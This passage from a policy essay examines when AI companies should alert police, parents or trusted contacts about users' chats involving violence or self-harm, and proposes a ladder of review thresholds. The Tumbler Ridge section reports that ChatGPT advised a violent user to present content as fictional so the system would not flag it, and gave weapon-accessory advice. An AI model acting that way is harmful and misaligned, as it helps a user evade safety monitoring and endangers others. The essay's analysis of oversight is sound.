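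Dropping the requirement that harm be imminent is a much smaller concession than reporting people on a chance of one in 200,000. It lets the police act earlier against someone who has revealed a harmful purpose, but an interest in viruses alone still doesn't justify a report.

### Checking people before they ask

Most people who ask expert questions about viruses or software flaws are probably students or people doing their jobs. Suppose Elena, a microbiology student, asks why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Software can't easily tell her from someone who plans to cause harm, and reading more of her chats may not help, since both would write about the same laboratory techniques.

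A company can instead ask Elena's laboratory to prove what it does before she asks anything. OpenAI's programme for biologists admits organisations after checking the institution and the purpose of the work. Its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also accepts individuals who verify their identity. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue service.

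Verification makes a large difference to what a user can get help with. Security specialists often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will repair it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Verified users still can't get help with everything. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, Astra under Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests.

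OpenAI concedes that account restrictions are a "coarse tool" and that its software may flag valuable defensive work. Trusted access spares many people who do this work from explaining themselves after a flag. But Elena has to give up her anonymity even though she has done nothing suspicious, and a talented amateur without an institution may not get into the biology programme. Verified people can also become dangerous or lose control of their accounts, which is presumably one reason OpenAI continues to monitor them.

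Verification works for a laboratory because it can show that it has a legitimate use for dangerous knowledge. Martin has no comparable way to prove that he won't attack his supervisor, so companies still have to rely on suspicion when the danger is ordinary violence.

### Why OpenAI treated self-harm differently

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy alone doesn't explain why it treated threats against other people differently, since Martin's outburst is private too. A better explanation is that in a self-harm case, the person whose life is in danger is also the person whose privacy the company would violate, whereas Martin's supervisor never agreed to risk harm to protect Martin's privacy.

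Self-harm also comes up in chats far more often than plans to attack someone. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users expressed suicidal intent in a given week. Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million of the service's 800 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had called emergency services about one in a thousand of them, it would have made 1,200 calls a week, or more than 15,000 a quarter. It made just over 200 referrals for all reasons in the third quarter of 2026.

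Most of those calls would have concerned people who were not about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would kill themselves over the next couple of years. Over two years, that averages about one in 3,000 per week, but someone who describes preparations for tonight is in much greater danger.

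Clinicians struggle to predict suicide even though they have better information than a chatbot company. The most reliable warning sign is an earlier suicide attempt or self-injury, which most AI systems have no record of. People can also move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. A reviewer who opens the chat an hour later may be judging a state of mind that has passed, or may miss that the user has become worse since they stopped typing.

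### What parents and chosen contacts learn

OpenAI has mainly responded by telling someone other than the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent when software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the conversation and receives only the information OpenAI considers necessary to keep the teenager safe.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose a trusted contact, who must accept the role within a week and can give it up later. Before any notice goes out, ChatGPT encourages the user to approach the contact directly and suggests ways to begin. In the notice, OpenAI asks the contact to check in and links to advice on having that conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

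A mistaken notice to a friend does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the company can notify a friend on weaker evidence. The notice can still reach someone unsafe. An adult can avoid naming a violent husband as a contact, but a teenager whose parent is notified has no such choice, and for some teenagers the parent is the reason for the distress.

These alerts also fail when they are most needed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such a failure. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read. Lowering the threshold for alerts without hiring more reviewers may only make urgent cases wait longer.

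### Does the threat of rescue keep people silent?

Crisis hotlines sometimes call the police when they believe a caller is in imminent danger. People with experience of suicidal crises, and others in the field, told Saltz and Leibowicz that these rescues can go badly, especially for members of minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a hospital will hold them against their will.

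We can't estimate from this testimony how many people stay away. It is consistent with the research that Cheon and colleagues cite on patients who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, and with the lawyer's account of children in Florida who found involuntary examinations traumatic. Nobody seems to have measured the effect among chatbot users.

The size of that effect could decide the question. Suppose, using invented figures, that emergency calls by a chatbot company would save 50 lives a year. Ten million people a year tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and a calm reply and a helpline number save one in 50,000 of them, or 200 people. If the calls frightened a quarter of these users into silence, the company would lose as many lives as it saved. If they frightened only one in twenty, it would save 40 more people than it lost. A company therefore can't judge its policy only by the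 people it rescues.

A company still has good reason to send help to a few people. Someone who has already begun an attempt may not be able to use a helpline number. The most isolated users may have no friend to name as a contact, and a friend who is named may be asleep when needed. A crisis can also pass, so a person rescued against their will may later be glad of it. When the evidence of danger is strong, following a general policy of respecting a user's silence could mean letting them die.

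If a company does call, it should ask for medical or mental health responders wherever they are available, though police officers may come anyway.

### What has changed since August 2025

OpenAI made an exception for teenagers within weeks. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it might notify the police if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that Altman said alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent.

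OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change for adults by early December 2026. In its April 2026 notice, the company still ties police referrals to harm to *others*. It offers suicidal users crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help. The evaluators who credited OpenAI with excluding self-harm from referrals were therefore right about adults, but the exclusion no longer covers every teenager.

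Even for adults, it covers only reports the company makes unprompted. If a worried sister called the police and an officer sent an emergency request, OpenAI could release the data, because its policy on such requests covers danger to anyone, including the user.

Meta has chosen differently and plans to contact emergency services about imminent suicides. If both companies published what happened afterwards, including whether users became less willing to mention suicide, comparing the results would be more useful than knowing either company's reasons.

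### Change the recipient before the evidence

How much evidence a company needs and whom it tells should both depend on the kind of harm, but the company should first ask whether someone other than the police could prevent it. A trusted friend can sit with a suicidal user all night. Another AI company can stop a banned user from resuming a weapons project on its own chatbot, which is why de Mello Barreto wants a central system for warning other developers.

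The evidence required should then depend on what the chosen recipient can do to an innocent user. Even a warning to other developers could shut Elena out of every major chatbot at once because one company misread her experiment. She would need a way to appeal to all of those developers.

Graver harm can justify refusing an answer or having a specialist read a flagged chat on weaker evidence. The evidence needed to report a user should drop much less, because Elena can find another way to finish her experiment if she is refused an answer, but she can't undo an arrest. Before a company reports her, it should have evidence that she means to hurt people, however frightening the virus is.

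The same holds for self-harm, where someone could also die. A reviewer who is unsure can alert the contact the user chose. She should send strangers to the user's home only if she has specific signs that the user is likely to die before anyone gentler can get there.

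## What would a workable set of thresholds look like?

Cheon and colleagues have probably made the most detailed public attempt to say when a company may report a chat. They set eight criteria, each of which is required, presumptive or recommended. A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. If a referral fails a presumptive criterion, the company needs an exception that it published in advance. Recommended criteria give users more protection, but a company can justify a referral without meeting them.

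| Criterion | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** someone's life or physical safety is at serious risk | Required | All three laws |
| **Imminence:** the harm is about to happen | Presumptive | All three laws, in some form |
| **Identifiable target:** a person, place or group | Presumptive | California's rules only |
| **Judgment:** the decision rests on facts in the chat, a person reviews it, and the company has published which facts count | Required | The laws for the use of facts; the study's own proposal for the rest |
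| **Recipient:** the police hear only about risks to other people | Recommended | The study's own proposal |
| **Minimal information:** the company sends only what is necessary and says what kinds of data it sends | Required | HIPAA and the emergency exception |
| **Later use:** the state needs separate permission to punish the user for the chat itself | Recommended, for the state | A US rule on addiction treatment records |
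| **Notice:** the company explains its criteria beforehand and tells the user after a referral | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | HIPAA for the first part; the study's own proposal for the second |

The three laws are HIPAA, California's rules for psychotherapists and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. A condition that all three share is normally required, which would make imminence a requirement. Cheon and colleagues make it presumptive instead, because strictly requiring it would stop a company from reporting a user who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date or place.

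They allow a narrow exception for such a user. The chat must show concrete means and preparations, and a person must confirm from the context that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. Martin's rifle would count as means, but he has never written what it is for.

They also discuss a user who writes that he will kill his family and then himself. The company would report the threat against his family, direct him to crisis support, and send only the part of the text about the family. That last step seems unwise, because officers who go to an armed man's door need to know that he expects to die.

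### Do the criteria lean too heavily on analogy?

Ranking criteria by how many laws support them is fragile, because the result depends on which laws are counted. If the study had included Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires only a suspicion, imminence would no longer have had the support of every law counted. Cheon and colleagues say that agreement among the laws doesn't by itself determine a criterion's strength, and that they also weighed how serious and reversible the harm is. They acknowledge that they used only US law and that choosing the criteria involved value judgments.

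Several of the criteria don't depend on the analogy with therapists. A company should have a person read a chat before it calls the police because most flags are wrong. The case for sending the police only the text they need doesn't depend on the analogy either. The requirements that a threat be imminent and have an identifiable target depend on it more, and the study already lets a company depart from both.

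A bigger problem is that the criteria list the kinds of facts that matter but don't specify how sure a reviewer must be, beyond requiring good faith. They also set no threshold for reading chats, which affects far more users than reporting does. The study accepts detection and human review to prevent abuse as long as the company discloses their scope and standards.

### Would they have caught Tumbler Ridge?

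*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises the first published account of what Van Rootselaar had typed, which appeared in the magazine Mother Jones in September 2026. OpenAI reportedly closed her first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios targeting a famous real shopping mall. The Mother Jones article doesn't disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Its author, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of her chats (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

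If the article is right, the first account was more explicit than OpenAI's public statements suggested. A reviewer could have counted a mall as an identifiable target. But nothing published shows that an attack was imminent, and the narrow exception would have required preparations and confirmed intent. No report says that her chats in that account mentioned a gun she owned, and OpenAI's employees disagreed about her intent. A reviewer who applied the criteria faithfully in June 2025 would probably not have called the police.

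The second account looks different. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and the chatbot reportedly advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that the system would never flag it again. She asked about attacking a college campus with a particular model of shotgun. On the day of the killings, she asked when shootings occur during school hours. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers another report that the chatbot advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, which would be evidence of preparation.

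A reviewer who had read all of that could reasonably have used the narrow exception. But Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account, and a referral rule can't help if nobody reads the chat. The reported advice also weakens the evidence, because reviewers rely on fictional framing to recognise novelists, and the chatbot apparently advised a dangerous user to adopt it.

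### What threat assessors look for

Schools, employers and police forces have dealt with people whose behaviour worries others for much longer than AI companies have. Many use threat assessment, in which people trained in mental health and policing gather information about someone and decide how to intervene. They try to work out whether the person is moving towards an attack, which they can't judge from how alarming one sentence sounds.

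Threat assessors look for a target, a weapon, a time and signs of preparation. They also look for fixation, where a grievance takes over more and more of someone's life. If Martin wrote about his supervisor every night and stopped mentioning anything else, that would worry an assessor more than a single day of anger. His letter to an employment lawyer would reassure the assessor.

Assessors also look for "leakage", when someone lets another person know that he intends to do harm. An earlier Mother Jones article (2026), based on interviews with five threat assessment leaders, treats violent chats as a new form of leakage. That may be right, but a man who types a plan to a chatbot may think he has told nobody, whereas if he tells his sister, she can stop him or ask for help. Nobody seems to have tested whether violent chats predict violence as well as leakage to another person does.

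Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told the magazine that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation" because a vulnerable person can find validation for a grievance and practical help with an attack in the same place. For example, the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asked it what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun.

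None of those questions is a threat, so software that looks only for threats could miss all of them. An assessor who saw them together would notice a place, a time and an interest in earlier attackers. But thousands of students want to know when the student union is busy, and the question about the shotgun came too late for any human review.

Assessors can also talk to a teacher, a relative or a doctor. In Van Rootselaar's case, they could have learned of the involuntary hospital stay and the 2023 fire at her home that Mother Jones reports.

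### How well do the checklists predict violence?

Professionals often organise these signs with a checklist. One of the best known is the TRAP-18, which the psychologist Reid Meloy developed to help investigators set priorities among possible terrorists. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which he co-wrote, explains that the checklist has ten longer-term characteristics and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack.

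Four of the eight signs have distinguished attackers from other people of concern in several studies: preparing for an attack, identifying with warriors or earlier attackers, showing a burst of activity connected with the target, and believing that only violence is left. Communicating a direct threat is among the eight but not these four, although it is probably the sign that chat software detects most easily.

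*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of the TRAP-18 and five similar tools. The studies had 1,106 participants in total, averaging about 58 per sample. TRAP-18 assessments had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with actual attacks, which is fairly strong, but results varied widely between studies.

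In all of those studies, the researchers already knew who had attacked, and most relied on public material such as news reports and biographies. Journalists dig much deeper into the life of a killer than that of someone who never attacked anyone, so they are bound to find more warning signs in the killer's life. None of the studies tested whether an assessment made beforehand predicted what a person did next. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes an early study of 22 attackers in Europe that had no comparison group, and warns of bias when developers test their own tools.

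WAVR-21, a checklist for threats at work, would suit Martin's case better, but published tests of whether it predicts violence are hard to find.

Researchers have properly tested older tools for predicting general violence, in studies of prisoners and psychiatric patients. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* reports that independent researchers have validated the original Violence Risk Appraisal Guide more than 60 times. Given one person who became violent and one who didn't, the original guide ranks the violent person as higher risk about 66 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

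*Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* tested another tool, the HCR-20, on institutionalised offenders with psychotic disorders. At one cut-off it flagged 70 percent of those who were physically violent and 25 percent of those who were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Only 31 percent of the people it rated high were physically violent. The invented company's investigators had a ratio of 40, and 71 percent of the users they considered dangerous were attackers. With the HCR-20's ratio, that share would have been about 14 percent.

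The comparison is rough, because the offenders had little in common with ordinary chatbot users. Still, a company that expects its investigators to be right most of the time assumes they can do much better than tested tools do on people clinicians have met.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that these tools should not be the only basis for an important security decision, but are useful lists of what to consider. A company should use them the same way. A checklist makes every reviewer look for the same signs, including the reassuring ones, and write down what she found, but it can't turn her answers into a probability.

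### A proposed ladder

The following set of thresholds combines ideas from several sources, and no company or legislature has adopted it. Its conditions for referral come mainly from Cheon and colleagues, its levels of suspicion from police law, its list of relevant facts from threat assessment, and its use of written reasons from the record of New York's street stops.

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | Text seen | What the company records | What the user is told |
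|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated flag** | Messages that fit a published category of serious violence | Software, at a cut-off set by a named manager | All chats, by software only | The messages and category behind the flag | In advance, that software scans chats and for what |
| **Human review** | A type of flag that earlier reviews have shown to be worth reading | The same manager, who chooses which types of flag staff open | The flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies | Facts for and against danger, and the reason for closing or continuing | Nothing individually, unless the company warns or restricts the user |
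| **In-depth investigation** | Reasonable suspicion: specific facts suggesting that this user may intend serious violence | Two reviewers who judge the case separately | Parts of the history that bear on target, means, timing, preparation, fixation or an innocent explanation | What the investigator searched for, what she found and what connects it | Afterwards, that it took place, unless telling the user would be dangerous |
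| **Referral** | A fair probability that the user intends to kill or seriously injure someone and could do it, plus either an imminent attack on an identifiable target or concrete preparations | A threat assessment specialist outside the review team | The police receive the relevant exchanges and identifying details | The deciding facts, the doubts, the agency and later the outcome | After the danger has passed, with the reasons |

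The ladder uses the "fair probability" standard from probable cause but applies it to what the user is about to do, not to a past crime. The specialist will often be guessing, so the company should compare her decisions with what the police find and raise the threshold if too few of her weakest cases prove justified.

An in-depth investigation has a limit because almost any long chat history contains a few frightening sentences. The investigator would search for the supervisor's name or mentions of weapons, and would not read Martin's questions about his marriage. She would also have to search for harmless explanations, because she can't ask him what he meant.

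Some cases can't wait for two readers and a specialist. If a user writes that he is on his way to kill someone, the reviewer on duty should be able to call the police at once. The specialist would check the decision the same day, and the company could withdraw the report or add to it.

The ladder also has a gap at the bottom, because contracts largely keep OpenAI from accessing the chats of the more than nine million people who use ChatGPT through business accounts. One threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence at work. If Martin had typed his messages on an employer's account, probably no one would have read them.

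### The known cases on the ladder

The next table lists what is public about each account. Most of it comes from one side or is secondhand, and an empty category may only mean that nobody has published the messages.

| | Van Rootselaar, first account | Van Rootselaar, second account | San Francisco | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Reportedly a famous mall | A campus and a classroom, in "hypothetical" questions | Anthropic's chief executive | The sheriff's office |
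| **Means** | Guns discussed; no report that she said she had one | A named model of shotgun | Said he had bought a rifle | Said she had got a gun |
| **Timing** | None public | Asked about school hours on the day of the attack | None public | "Right now", then a "last chance" |
| **Preparation** | None public | Possibly advice on weapon accessories, though the account is unclear | The claimed purchase | The claimed purchase |
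| **Fixation** | Several days of violent scenarios | Long violent fantasies, in one or both accounts | Not public | Two known messages, about 20 hours apart |

Van Rootselaar's first account would have reached an in-depth investigation, because several days of scenarios about killing people in a real place are specific facts, and some of the staff who read them thought the danger was real. It is doubtful that the account would have reached a referral. One reasonable reviewer could argue that using a real mall goes beyond fiction, while another could answer that crime novels also use real places and that nothing showed a weapon or a plan. On the public evidence, the second reviewer interprets the ladder better, so the ladder would probably have failed in this case, as OpenAI's old rule did.

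It might have changed what happened next. When she told ChatGPT about her ban, a flag should have sent the new account to a reviewer, who could have read it alongside the old file. Given the shotgun, the school setting and any questions about weapon parts, I expect most reviewers would have referred her, but I am judging after the killings and from passages a journalist selected.

The San Francisco messages would pass quickly to the specialist, because the man named a victim in them and said he had a weapon. No date has been made public, so a referral would depend on the exception for concrete preparations. Reviewers could disagree about tone. The man says he was joking, and only someone who has read the messages can judge whether that is plausible. The ladder would change how Anthropic handled the case more than whether it called the police. The specialist would work outside the company,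 since its chief executive was the target, and the police would receive the relevant messages along with the conclusion.

The Florida messages meet the conditions for referral on almost any reading, but reviewers could still disagree about when to refer them. After the first message, one reviewer might call at once because of the words "right now", while another might wait for some sign of a weapon. The woman mentioned a weapon in her second message, though reviewers would have only her word for it. The harder question in her case is what the state may do with the chat once officers have made sure nobody is in danger.

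### Second readings and dismissed cases

A reviewer who knows that a colleague has called a user dangerous will tend to agree, so the second reviewer should see the text without the first reviewer's verdict. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found good agreement between assessors in research settings, but in one of the two studies of everyday practice, agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When two reviewers disagree, the case should go to the specialist rather than to an executive who also has to think about publicity.

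Auditors should check dismissed cases as well as referrals. Suppose a company dismisses 10,000 cases after human review, and auditors reread 500 chosen at random. If they think 10 should have gone further, the best estimate for all 10,000 is 200, with a probable range of about 100 to 370. This would show how often reviewers fail to follow the company's own rule, but not how many of those users were attackers. The auditors should not know what happened to the users, because knowing about an arrest or a killing makes the right decision seem obvious in hindsight.

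*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports a larger request from the Canadian government. The minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. Solomon said Altman had told him the work was already under way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many cases it reread or how many it then reported. Those numbers would help show whether there were ten accounts like Van Rootselaar's first one or 10,000.

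### What came of the Canadian review?

Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to assess OpenAI's new safety protocols. On 10 April 2026 he said that the institute had gained access to all the protocols and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

No published findings had turned up by early December. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute posted guidance in July on what information AI evaluators should share, but its OpenAI report still seemed to be private or unfinished.

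Even a published report might answer only part of the question. Solomon spoke of access to protocols, but reviewers can ignore a sensible protocol, as New York's police ignored a respectable legal standard. To find out whether reviewers follow the protocols, the institute would have to read a sample of their decisions, with the users' names removed.

JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the coroner has separately ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role in the events before the shooting. The inquest may explain OpenAI's June 2025 decision better than anything published so far, but it can't show how the company treats other users because it covers only one case.

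### Notice and appeal

Cheon and colleagues recommend that the company tell a user about a referral once the risk has ended, though none of the laws they compared requires a company to volunteer such a notice. Under their proposal, the company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or break a legal duty of secrecy, but it would have to record why.

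The ladder also requires telling users about in-depth investigations, which is more debatable. A harmless user may be upset to learn that a stranger has searched two years of his chats, and may confide less afterwards. A dangerous user may learn to write more carefully. But a user who never hears of an investigation can't complain about it. A short notice some months later, without the details that triggered the flag, seems a fair compromise.

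An appeal can't undo a police visit, but it can keep the mistake from causing more harm. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear it. If Martin shows that he bought the rifle for deer season, the company should restore his account, correct its file and tell the police that it no longer considers him a danger. Without that correction, the company might treat his next angry message as a second warning sign, even though the first was a mistake.

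### Should prosecutors be able to use the chat?

A company may be right to report a chat even if the state would be wrong to punish the user for writing it. Cheon and colleagues therefore propose requiring a judge's approval before the state can punish a user for the reported chat itself. The judge could ask whether the report met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules.

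In Florida, a judge would want to know whether the woman had really bought a gun. A prosecutor could object that the law punishes written threats even if the writer has no weapon, and that a chatbot user deserves no special treatment. The best answer is that an ordinary threat harms people by frightening them, but words typed only to a chatbot frighten nobody until the company passes them on.

This proposal is modeled on a US rule that keeps addiction treatment records out of criminal cases against the patient unless the patient consents or a court allows it. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to seek treatment. That reasoning applies well to someone who asks a chatbot for help with violent thoughts, but poorly to someone who asks for help with an attack.

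Such a limit would also affect the threshold for referral, because a mistaken report would do less harm if it could lead to a conversation with an officer but not to a prosecution over the words alone. A company could then justify reporting on somewhat weaker evidence. Supporters of privacy might win better protection in court but also see more police visits.

### Counting what the police find

To help companies count outcomes, each referral could include a short form on which officers report whether they contacted the user, whether they found a weapon or other evidence of preparation, and whether they made an arrest. Companies should also publish how many forms officers don't return, since officers may be more likely to reply about their successes.

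What officers find is a better measure than whether they make an arrest, as with New York's weapon stops. It will still miss some dangerous people who hid their plans well or hadn't started preparing.

The figures should cover areas large enough to keep people from being identified. About 2,000 people live in Tumbler Ridge, and if a report listed one referral there, most of them would know whose chats the company had read.
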